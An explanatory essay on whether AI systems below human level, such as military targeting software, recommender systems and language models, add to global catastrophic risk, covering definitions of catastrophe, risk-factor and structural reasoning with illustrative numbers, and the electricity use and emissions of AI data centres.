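# Whether AI systems below human level can contribute to global catastrophic risks through their deployment

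## What counts as a global catastrophe and as AI below human level

Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps armies pick targets, ranks what people see on social media and writes much of the code at technology companies. None of the AI systems used for this matches a human at everything a human can do. Writing about AI disasters has often overlooked such systems. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that many of the proposed scenarios assume a machine with at least human-level general ability. A smaller body of work examines whether the way people use weaker systems can make a major war, a pandemic or a breakdown of infrastructure more likely or harder to deal with.

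In a crisis, a military staff may receive satellite images, drone video and intercepted messages faster than anyone can read them, while the commander wants to know what the other side is about to do. The US military already has software for this, the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven also contains a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A former technology chief of the programme told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes a more modest use, turning intelligence reports into plain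 language for officers and analysts.

Suppose one of these summaries is wrong and makes a defensive troop movement look like preparation for an attack. The officers reading it may come closer to shooting first, even though nobody has built a superhuman machine and the software has only performed its ordinary function.

That example is hypothetical, and a real one from the war in Iran is less clear. On 28 February 2026 a US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a preliminary assessment by Central Command, which found that US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school, and that the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times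 that the cause was probably human error and not new technology, and Klare calls AI's part in the strike unclear. Human error and AI could both have contributed, since people failed to update the map, and software that produces target lists in minutes leaves them less time to notice such a mistake.

### How bad a global catastrophe has to be

The Minab strike was horrific, but it was nowhere near a global catastrophe as researchers use the term. The usual starting point is *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), which applies the term to risks that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. Bostrom and Cirkovic admit that this definition is loose. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, falls short, while one that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion qualifies, even if some region of the world escapes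 unharmed. They deliberately leave the threshold between those points vague. By this measure, global catastrophes have happened many times, and their partial list includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the 1918 influenza pandemic and both world wars.

Other researchers set a much higher threshold. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a research agenda on worst-case climate change, defines global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing a quarter of the world's population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. It uses the term "decimation risk" for a loss of 10%. A quarter of the current population is about two billion people, some two hundred times the 10 million deaths that meet Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh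 and Higgins, 2025), a review of the field. It therefore counts as a global catastrophe under Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition but falls short of even the 10% threshold in *Climate Endgame*. Kemp and colleagues concede that their thresholds are partly arbitrary.

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, the US Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale, without giving a number (definition as reproduced by the think tank AEI). Congress also asked for an assessment of six areas of risk, one of which is the "use and development" of AI.

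There is no generally agreed definition of a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic's broad definition best suits a question about contributing causes because it includes past wars and pandemics. Ten million deaths gives a rough idea of the scale.

Existential risk is a narrower category than global catastrophic risk. Bostrom and Cirkovic reserve the term for risks that threaten to extinguish intelligent life originating on Earth, or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically. They treat these as an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks, and a special one because nobody can learn from the first mistake. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, under which an existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. That includes extinction, collapse without recovery, and permanent dystopia or stagnation. Congress counted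 only extinction. Kemp and colleagues call the usual definition "deeply ambiguous" because applying it requires people to say what they value in the long run.

A claim about AI can therefore be true of global catastrophe and false of existential risk. Nuclear war is the clearest example. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one modelling team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, through smoke that blocks sunlight for years and ruins harvests. Another team expects less soot and a milder outcome. Even the grimmer estimate leaves around three billion survivors, and the two researchers judge that nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly. If AI in command centres makes nuclear war more likely, then it contributes to global catastrophic risk. A further argument is needed to reach existential risk, for instance that the survivors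 could never rebuild, or that a weakened world would succumb to the next disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins do say that such a war would severely undermine the ability to respond to other threats, which supports such an argument but is far from completing it.

Pandemics and climate change could also cause a global catastrophe with little risk of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report no credible work that sets out a plausible route from a natural pandemic alone to extinction. They also cite the philosophers Ord and William MacAskill, who put the direct extinction risk from climate change very low, though Kemp and colleagues object that researchers have barely examined the worst cases. Conversely, a permanent worldwide tyranny might count as existential on Ord's definition even if comparatively few people died.

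Showing that today's AI systems cannot end humanity does not show that they could not help to kill fifty million people. Concentrating on extinction also draws attention to powerful future machines. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe three routes from AI to catastrophe, and the one they link most directly to extinction is the loss of control over a system with superhuman abilities. The other two, AI in warfare and AI that speeds up hazardous science, do not require such a system. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen defend the harder claim that existing AI can add to existential risk. Even if they are wrong, the claim about global catastrophe could still be true.

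### What "human-level" means

A human-level AI system would match people across the full range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any mathematician, but it is not human-level because it can do only arithmetic. Many researchers call a human-level system artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. This definition doesn't specify whether the standard is an average adult or the best specialist in each field, which is partly why forecasts of AGI's arrival are hard to compare.

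Much of the academic literature sorts AI by time instead. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen borrow definitions from Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020). Baum defines near-term AI as existing systems and those that developers are already working on and have a clear path to finishing without a research breakthrough. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and mid-term AI is whatever lies between the two.

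Baum lists six ways to divide the near term from the long term: by date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact or urgency. He defines the near term by feasibility and the long term by capability, taking one criterion from each side of a dispute among researchers. Those who want to concentrate on present systems tend to stress what is feasible and certain (the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worry about long-term AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars). Those who look further ahead stress how capable the machines might become and what would follow.

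The terms "near-term" and "long-term" therefore don't reliably indicate when a kind of AI will arrive. If Hassabis is right that AGI will arrive within two to three years, "long-term" AI will be here before 2030. Baum recognized that this could happen, and he warned that his terms were relative to 2019 and 2020 and would shift. They have shifted a great deal, since some of the AI that people use every day in 2026 had no clear path to being built when he wrote. Prunkl and Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), would replace the simple split with four separate dimensions so that researchers can state their priorities more clearly. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that the distinction has critics but keep it because they think precise definitions make it useful. That seems reasonable, provided nobody takes "near-term" to mean "weak" or "long-term" to mean "far off".

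"Below human level" has also become an awkward label, because it would make no sense if it referred to a system's best performance. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results that AI systems helped produce in ten days of November 2026, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers) and two nearly simultaneous proofs about which algebraic calculations are inherently hard. Hardly any human could have done this mathematics. AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps on their own, also often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

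Yet the people who build these systems still describe human-level AI as a future development. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports the company's view that AGI is close, and Kanchwala reports Hassabis's own forecast that it is two to three years away. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to announce AGI early, so their reluctance to do so is more informative. VentureBeat's account of the November results shows part of what is still missing, since human researchers chose the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results.

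"AI below human level" therefore has to refer to breadth of ability. The term covers AI systems now in use that do not match people across the full range of tasks, though they may outperform every human at a particular one. It includes language models that prove theorems and much narrower systems, such as the recommenders that choose the next video on a social media feed or the image-recognition software in Maven that draws a yellow box around a possible target.

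AI systems below human level can remain in consequential uses long after AGI is built, partly because military equipment lasts for decades. Baum mentions a 2016 report that found some US nuclear weapon systems still using 8-inch floppy disks from the 1970s. He also imagines a B-52H bomber, which the US Air Force plans to fly through the 2050s, still running algorithms from around 2020 at the end of its service.

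### Building a system and deploying it

Deploying an AI system means putting it to use in the world, and the people who deploy it are often not the people who built it. In Maven's case, the AI company Anthropic developed the language model, Claude. Palantir connected it to military data and software on classified networks, and officers and analysts used the result. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the permitted uses of Claude, which the Pentagon already had. Anthropic's terms restricted its use for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CSIS, when Anthropic refused to remove those restrictions, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

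The scale and setting of a deployment, and how much people rely on it, can each change while the underlying model stays the same. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, and CSIS infers from this that it would be roughly 80,000 a year later. NATO has its own version, which it declared fully operational in August 2026 after its headquarters had used the system in exercises, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). Setting matters because the same mistake that wastes someone's afternoon when a language model summarises customer complaints could kill people in a command centre.

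Reliance is the hardest of these to measure. The Pentagon's AI chief says in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. That leaves fewer separate tools to check it against. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. CSIS considers this a gain in productivity and holds that the system speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that human approval could become "a mere formality" as people come to trust the system's output. The exercises cannot settle this disagreement, because they showed that a small team could keep up with a large one but not how many bad targets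 twenty people would catch in a real war.

Two kinds of account connect AI with catastrophe, and they give different weight to deployment. Deployment-driven accounts tie the risk to how, where and how much people use existing AI. On this view, AI mostly acts as a risk factor, a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to it, and the danger can grow even if the technology does not improve. Capability-threshold models hold that serious risk begins when a system can do some specified thing, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. The most important task is then to recognize when a system has reached that point, and several AI companies and some lawmakers have written rules based on this approach.

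Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give an account of the first kind, arguing that AI can contribute to existential risk through causal paths that do not depend on hypothetical future capabilities. They say they do not try to work out AI's net effect, and they give little space to its benefits, such as its possible use in planning and coordinating responses to the same dangers. Their paper supports the claim that such paths exist. How much risk they create, and whether AI reduces risk by as much elsewhere, are separate questions that need evidence from each field.

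## How the use of AI can raise a risk that it does not create

Many claims about AI below human level concern risks that it could raise without creating, much as ice on a road makes collisions more likely and delays the ambulance. Nuclear weapons and deadly viruses existed before anyone used AI, and they would remain if everyone gave it up. But the way people use AI could change how likely they are to kill millions, or how well governments cope if they do.

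### Risk factors

Toby Ord wanted to make the idea of a risk factor more precise. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he explained how to measure one. Imagine a button that rules out war between great powers for the next hundred years and leaves the rest of the world as it is. The size of the risk factor is the amount by which pressing the button would lower the chance of catastrophe:

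*contribution of a factor = probability of catastrophe at its present level − probability at its lowest level*

Ord thought that eliminating great-power war would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He put the total risk over the coming century at one in six, so great-power war contributes about one in 60. By his estimates, that is much more than all natural risks combined.

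These numbers are one philosopher's guesses, and other guesses vary a lot. *Great power conflict*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that also produced the interview, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century between 0.05% and 2%, a fortyfold range. Unlike Ord's numbers, this range excludes war's effects on other risks.

Ord was measuring existential risk, but a great-power war can itself be a global catastrophe, as both world wars were. Anything that makes such a war more likely therefore adds directly to global catastrophic risk.

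The contributions of different factors to a risk can add up to more than the total risk. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe in which a country at war releases an engineered virus. Preventing the war would remove the whole 2%, and so would preventing the creation of the virus, so the two contributions add up to 4%. Similarly, if AI accounted for a tenth of the risk of war, other causes could still account for more than nine tenths.

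Some conditions lower the probability of catastrophe. *Existential risk factor*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls these "security factors", and Ord's example is better education. AI could be a risk factor in one use and a security factor in another.

### From AI to other dangers

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen applied Ord's concept to existing AI by drawing a graph. AI is on the left, its effects on society are in the middle, and the sources of existential risk are on the right. Arrows connect them wherever the researchers see a causal link.

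The intermediate effects are mostly changes in who has power over whom. AI could intensify rivalry between states, leading governments to skimp on safety, fund autonomous weapons and cooperate less on everything else. Even an unfounded fear of a rival's rise could have this effect. AI has also helped make technology companies rich enough to resist governments. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine, until they reached a deal. Facial recognition and similar tools also give states more power over their citizens, and a government that can watch everybody may be very hard to remove.

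Other effects concern information. Recommender systems pick content that holds people's attention, which is often content that makes them angry. Realistic fake videos can deceive people and also let politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fake. The graph also includes cybersecurity, where AI helps both attackers breaking into networks and defenders trying to detect them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen lean towards thinking that attackers gain more, but they acknowledge that this is disputed.

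Some of these changes would weaken the response to almost any danger. A polarised legislature finds it harder to pass laws about pandemics or climate change, and a government absorbed in an arms race has less money and attention for either. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call these general risk factors. The other links are more specific:

| What happens | Where it starts | What it makes worse |
|---|---|---|
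| AI arms race | Relations between states | Risk from unaligned AGI; diversion of resources from other dangers |
| Great-power war | Relations between states | Nuclear and biological risk |
| Deliberate misuse of AI | AI itself | Biological risk; disinformation on social media |
| Carbon emissions from training AI | AI itself | Environmental risk |
| Surveillance | Relations between states and citizens | Risk of a stable repressive regime |
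| Lobbying and disputes over regulation | Relations between states and companies | Political decision-making |
| Changes in collective behaviour | Social media | Biological and environmental risk; political decision-making |

("Unaligned AGI" means a human-level system whose goals conflict with those of humanity. The link is that habits of cutting corners, once a race has established them, might persist until someone builds such a system.)

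The last row concerns conspiracy theories about vaccines, which spread widely on social media during the Covid-19 pandemic. A recommender that promotes them could lead fewer people to get vaccinated, so that a future virus kills more people than it otherwise would. Each step is plausible, and none requires the recommender to be highly intelligent. But the steps need evidence, and the effect is hard to measure because it depends on what millions of people believe.

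Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively judge that AI's effect on relations between states deserves the most attention, because those relations affect five of the six sources of risk in their graph. Surveillance affects only one, the repressive regime. But relations between states link directly to only three sources (nuclear weapons, biological weapons and unaligned AGI), so the count of five seems to depend on the general effect of diverted resources, which would apply to nearly anything.

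Counting arrows is a poor way to compare risks. One strong link can matter more than five weak ones, and the count depends on how Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew the boxes. For instance, they treat cybersecurity as a contributor to tension between states and give it no link of its own to any catastrophe. The graph contains no numbers and leaves out AI's benefits, and they call deductions about relative size "speculative at best". Their judgement about relations between states may well be right. Ord's estimate for great-power war supports it better than the arrows do, but that estimate covers war in general rather than AI's part in it.

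Later work has not filled the gap. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traced step-by-step routes to six kinds of catastrophe but assigned no probabilities to them. In the case of environmental damage, the danger comes from data centres that use so much power, which Chin notes has nothing to do with how capable the AI models are. Chin calls geopolitical conflict a "second-order" risk because the harm comes from the race to develop AI, and almost any incident could set it off.

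### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

A graph like this can make every contribution look alike, so it helps to ask which part of a disaster AI would change. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) object to the usual picture of an existential risk as a single event that would directly kill everyone. They want researchers to consider a hazard together with the vulnerabilities and exposures in human systems.

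In an earthquake, the shaking is the hazard, badly built houses are a vulnerability, and the number of people living near the fault is the exposure. The same earthquake in an empty desert would hurt nobody. *What could go wrong?* describes a similar approach in a 2023 report by the UN's disaster-risk office, which covers hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe when combined with matching vulnerabilities and exposures.

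In a pandemic, AI could affect hazard, vulnerability and exposure. It could change the hazard by helping somebody design a more dangerous virus. It could make a population more vulnerable by spreading false claims about vaccines. And if hospitals in many countries came to depend on one AI service, more of them would be exposed to its failure during the outbreak. Only the first of these requires an AI system with any skill in biology, so testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge would not detect the other two.

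Greater vulnerability can raise the risk of a global catastrophe even if disasters become no more frequent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a virus would kill 8 million people in a society that trusts its health authorities and 12 million in one that doesn't. Only the second death toll passes the 10 million that clearly makes a global catastrophe. Whatever destroyed the trust would then have contributed to a global catastrophe without making outbreaks more likely.

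### Structural risk

AI safety researchers often sort harms into accidents, in which a system does something nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this division focuses on the last step before the harm and misses much of what leads up to it. A technology can work exactly as designed, in the hands of people who mean well, and still make disaster more likely by changing everyone's incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call for a structural perspective on such cases.

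One historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Armies had to mobilise by train, and the timetables interlocked, so governments faced rapid, all-or-nothing decisions. On one prominent interpretation, this helped start and widen the war, although nobody misused the trains and they did not malfunction. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. If a country fears that its rival can use AI to sift sensor data and find its hidden missiles and submarines, it might feel pressure in a crisis to act before it loses them. AI would have made the resulting war more likely, even if neither side used AI in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer this as an illustration and leave open how plausible it is.

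They compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set it off. If they are right, changing the behaviour of one government or company will often barely change the risk. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed", but an adversary could give the same reason for responding to the United States.

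Incentives can also cause what looks like a technical fault. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

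*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, says the Uber crash could count as both an accident and a case of bad incentives. One reader replied that "accident" was too kind, since the engineers surely knew the car would be less safe. Part of the dispute is about blame. In a comment on another post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah observes that people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas the word "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

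A factor can contribute to a risk without being to blame for it, and only its contribution matters for estimating the risk. The *Clarifications* post therefore treats structure as a way of looking at any risk. On this view, one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular danger, but it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The post's phrase "'Non-AI' risks partly caused by AI" is a useful name for most of what Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe.

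### What a tenth more risk would amount to

Nobody has a good estimate of how much any use of AI raises the risk of a major war, but invented numbers can illustrate what such an estimate would mean. Suppose a war large enough to be a global catastrophe has a 1% chance of starting in any given year. The chance of avoiding such a war for twenty years is then 0.99^20, or about 81.8%, which leaves an 18.2% chance of war over two decades.

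Now suppose that the use of AI in command centres raises the yearly risk by a tenth, to 1.1%:

*1 − 0.989²⁰ = 0.198, or 19.8%*

The difference is 1.6 percentage points. If the war killed 10 million people, that would come to about 160,000 additional deaths on average, from a change that sounds trivial when expressed as 0.1% a year. (The calculation treats every year as alike and independent of the last. Real risk is probably concentrated in a few crises, and so AI's effect might be too.)

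If AI raised the yearly risk of war from 1% to 1.1%, the increase would be practically impossible to detect. If a war did break out in some year, the odds would be ten to one that it would have happened that year without AI as well, assuming that AI only ever adds to the danger. No historian could therefore conclude from that war that AI had caused it. Telling the two rates apart statistically would take tens of thousands of years of records. Evidence about AI and war therefore has to come from studying the steps between the use of AI and the outbreak of war, such as whether officers advised by AI choose more aggressive options in exercises.

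*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a general formula for getting from catastrophic risk to existential risk. It multiplies the chance of a global catastrophe by the chance that humanity then fails to avoid an existential outcome, and adds the chance of reaching such an outcome by some other route. If one war in a hundred led to extinction or permanent collapse, AI's 1.6 percentage points of catastrophic risk would become 0.016 percentage points of existential risk, or about one in 6,000. The formula is true by definition and supplies no estimates. Applying it to war would also require showing that the war caused the collapse rather than merely coinciding with it.

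### Compared with what?

The tenth in that example comes from comparing two worlds that are identical except for one use of AI. Real data rarely include such a pair. Comparing the world before AI with the world after it is a poor substitute, because too much else has changed. Ord wrote in a later update that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war. Anyone who measured nuclear danger in 2019 and again in 2026, and attributed the difference to AI, would wrongly count the effects of that invasion as effects of AI.

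A harm that involves AI might have happened without it, so it also matters what people would have done instead. The Minab strike should be compared with a case in which the same officers had the same outdated maps but no software to generate the target list. They might have noticed the school, or they might have copied the old entry by hand.

The answer also depends on whose use of AI the comparison removes. If two rival states both use AI to speed up their decisions and only one stops, the danger may barely change, or may even grow if the slower state becomes more nervous. If both stop, the danger may fall a lot. Comparisons that remove one state's use at a time could therefore find that neither state contributes anything, although together they contribute a great deal. In the earlier case of the war and the virus, by contrast, the separate contributions added up to more than the whole.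 For structural risks, it is usually more informative to compare against a world where everyone stops at once, but that is also the hardest change to bring about because it requires an agreement.

An estimate of AI's net effect on risk has to subtract the risk that AI removes. Suppose the AI systems in the invented war example still raise the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points, but also lower it by 0.15 points by catching false alarms. The yearly risk then falls from 1% to 0.95%, and the risk over twenty years falls from 18.2% to 17.4%. The harmful effect is as strong as before, but the systems as a whole make war less likely. Counting only the harmful effect would therefore get the direction of the net effect wrong, as would counting only the false alarms caught if the harmful effect were the larger one.

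The benefits of AI should be weighed against its harms only when the two are hard to separate. AI that helps to design vaccines may well lower the risk from pandemics, but a government could keep it while removing AI from its nuclear command system, so these uses should be assessed separately. A general-purpose language model is harder to assess because the same product may help one person to defend a network and another to attack it. Nobody can easily keep the first use and drop the second, so the assessment should consider their net effect.

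### When a contribution is too small to count

Ord worried that his concept of a risk factor could cover almost everything, since anything that indirectly affects a catastrophe could count. People might then persuade themselves that whatever they already wanted to work on reduces the risk of human extinction. Great-power war is a big risk factor, and for that reason nearly everything, from trade to school textbooks, affects it a little.

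A long chain of causes often weakens an effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a recommender system raises political hostility by 10%, and that each later step passes on a fifth of the proportional change. Hostility then makes a botched pandemic response 2% more likely, and the botched response raises the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.4%. Robert Wiblin, one of Ord's interviewers, suspected that people are drawn to stories in which several things go wrong because the extra detail makes them vivid, even though each added condition can only make the whole story less likely. But a long chain can still produce a large effect. The railway timetables were several steps away from the fighting in 1914, and their effect was large if the prominent interpretation is right.

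When AI raises another risk indirectly, the size of that risk may matter more than the number of steps between them. Ord put the chance that a natural pandemic ends humanity's prospects this century at about one in 10,000. He considered a case in which there is a one-in-20 chance of extreme climate change, which would multiply another risk by ten. Applied to natural pandemics, that case adds only about one in 22,000 to the risk. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics was one in 30, so a condition that raised this risk by only a tenth would add one in 300, more than seventy times as much. By the same reasoning, a slight effect of AI on a large risk deserves more attention than a large effect on a tiny one.

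Precise estimates of very small contributions to risk deserve suspicion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an analyst concludes that some use of AI adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but one such analysis in a hundred contains a serious error. The chance of error is then far larger than the calculated risk, so the estimate is unreliable and does not prove that the use is safe. There is also no standard method for making such estimates. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* reviewed 67 numerical claims about existential hazards and found no uniquely best way to produce them.

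Without good numbers, it is reasonable to require at least that someone can name a particular use of AI, identify the step towards catastrophe that it changes, and explain why stopping it would noticeably reduce a danger that is already substantial. Faulty AI summaries in a nuclear crisis meet this standard well enough to justify a closer look. The promotion of false vaccine claims during a pandemic might also meet it, if people change their behaviour as a result. The claim that social media makes a world war more likely by making everyone angrier does not yet meet it, though harms too small to matter individually might still add up.

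## Climate change: the electricity AI uses and the activities it speeds up

Climate change is a good first case for applying this standard because researchers can measure emissions from any source in tonnes and convert the tonnes into degrees of warming.

*Aligning artificial intelligence with climate change mitigation* (Kaack et al., 2022) describes three channels through which AI affects emissions. The first is computing, which includes the electricity and equipment that AI needs. The second is the direct effect of AI applications, such as software that helps an oil company find a deposit or helps a building waste less heat. The third is AI's effect on the wider economy, for example by making people richer, so that they buy and travel more. Computing has the best data and gets most of the public attention, but the other two channels may well matter more.

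### The electricity that AI uses

The most complete figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA). It estimates that the world's data centres, which run AI and most other online services, used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025. It expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, raising their share of the world's electricity use from a little over 1.5% to around 3%. Their consumption rose by 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

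The IEA's older *Energy supply for AI* projects that power stations will generate just over 1,000 TWh for data centres in 2030. Part of the difference between the two figures is electricity lost in the grid between the power station and the server.

Most of this electricity does not yet go to AI. Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the full report behind the agency's new figures, expect AI-focused data centres to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of slides on the same findings, shows conventional data centres' use growing by about 40% over those years. These figures imply that AI-focused centres used roughly 140 TWh in 2025, a bit under 30% of the data-centre total, and will use about half of the total in 2030. Attributing all data-centre electricity to AI therefore overstates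 AI's current share by a factor of about three. The split is approximate because some AI runs on ordinary servers.

### The claim about 300 tonnes

Early worries about AI and the climate were mostly about training, the process that builds a model, rather than everyday use. One popular claim, still repeated in 2022, was that training a single language model emits about 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2).

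The number comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which estimated emissions of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and compared this to the lifetime emissions of five cars. But that estimate was for an architecture search, in which a computer tries thousands of possible designs for a model to find a good one. Developers need to do this only once for a design they can then use many times. The same paper estimated about 0.65 tonnes for training BERT, a well-known language model of the time.

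The estimate of 284 tonnes was far too high even for the search. Google had run the original search and knew which machines it had used. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, recalculated the emissions as 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Strubell's team had assumed standard graphics chips in an average American data centre, while Google had used its own, more efficient chips in a more efficient building, which explains a factor of nearly five. The remaining factor of about 19 arose because Strubell's team assumed the search had tested its candidate designs on the full-sized task, when it had used a small version.

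Google has an obvious interest in low numbers, but the same paper estimated 552 tonnes for training GPT-3, the 2020 model from its competitor OpenAI. So 300 tonnes was wrong for the model it described and too low for GPT-3, a much bigger model released a year later. Either number is tiny compared with the emissions of all data centres, which are well over a hundred million tonnes a year. Spencer and Singh report that AI's energy use has shifted decisively from training models to running them.

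### Why total use rises while each task needs less

The energy AI needs for a given task is falling at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. Google reports that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold over the twelve months to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours.

Several improvements compound to reduce the energy used per task. Spencer and Singh cite research showing that the computation needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. Leading AI chips also do 30 to 40% more work per watt each year. Those two trends alone would cut the energy per task by a factor of nearly four each year. The rest of the reduction has to come from other improvements, such as processing many requests together, storing answers for reuse and sending easy questions to smaller models.

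AI would need little electricity if people only asked it short questions. Spencer and Singh consider 10 billion queries a day, about the number of internet searches worldwide, and assume a generous 1 watt-hour for each. That would total 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of the electricity data centres use.

But people now use AI systems for much more than answering short questions. An AI agent calls a language model repeatedly during a single task, and each call may involve long chains of reasoning. The IEA roughly estimates that the chips running a medium-sized model use about 0.05 watt-hours to generate a short text, and about 50 watt-hours for a task done by an agent with reasoning, a thousand times as much. Ten billion of those tasks a day would use over 180 TWh a year, more than all AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

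There is also a limit to how much text people can read. Kauf points out that today's data-centre electricity could generate more simple text than the world's adults could read in a year. Agents avoid this limit because they can keep working and using electricity when nobody is waiting for an answer. How much electricity agents will use is hard to predict. The companies that have published figures for a single prompt have not said how they will divide their planned capacity between training, video, agents and everything else.

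Part of the growth is a rebound effect, the extra consumption that follows when efficiency makes an activity cheaper. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were making coal power cheaper and Britain was burning more coal. If energy per task halves, total energy use falls only if people do less than twice as many tasks. The number of AI tasks has grown by far more than that. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If energy per task did fall tenfold, they did the equivalent of fifteen times as much work.

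People also use AI more because it has improved, so not all of that growth is rebound. Electricity is also not the main reason AI is expensive. Spencer and Singh report that an advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 to build per kilowatt of capacity. A kilowatt running all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $700 at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Five years of electricity would therefore cost less than a tenth as much as construction, and an improvement that saved only electricity would barely change the price of AI. Improvements that make AI much cheaper let each chip do more work, which also saves electricity.

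Shortages are currently holding back growth in electricity use more than efficiency gains are. Electrical transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines take about five, and a grid connection can take five to ten. Memory for AI chips will probably remain scarce until at least late 2027. The IEA has therefore kept its forecast for 2030 close to last year's, although big technology companies plan to raise their investment by 75% in 2026. The IEA is much less certain about what happens after 2030, when the shortages should ease.

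### Where the electricity comes from

Emissions depend on the local grid as well as on the amount of electricity. The IEA estimated in April 2025 how much each source contributes to the electricity that data centres consume:

| | Coal | Natural gas | Nuclear | Renewables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | about 30% | 26% | 15% | 27% |
| United States | about 15% | over 40% | about 20% | 24% |
| China | nearly 70% | a few per cent | nearly 10% | nearly 20% |

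The agency expects renewables and nuclear power together to reach 85% in Europe by 2030. A data centre in eastern China therefore emits several times as much CO2 as it would in most of Europe.

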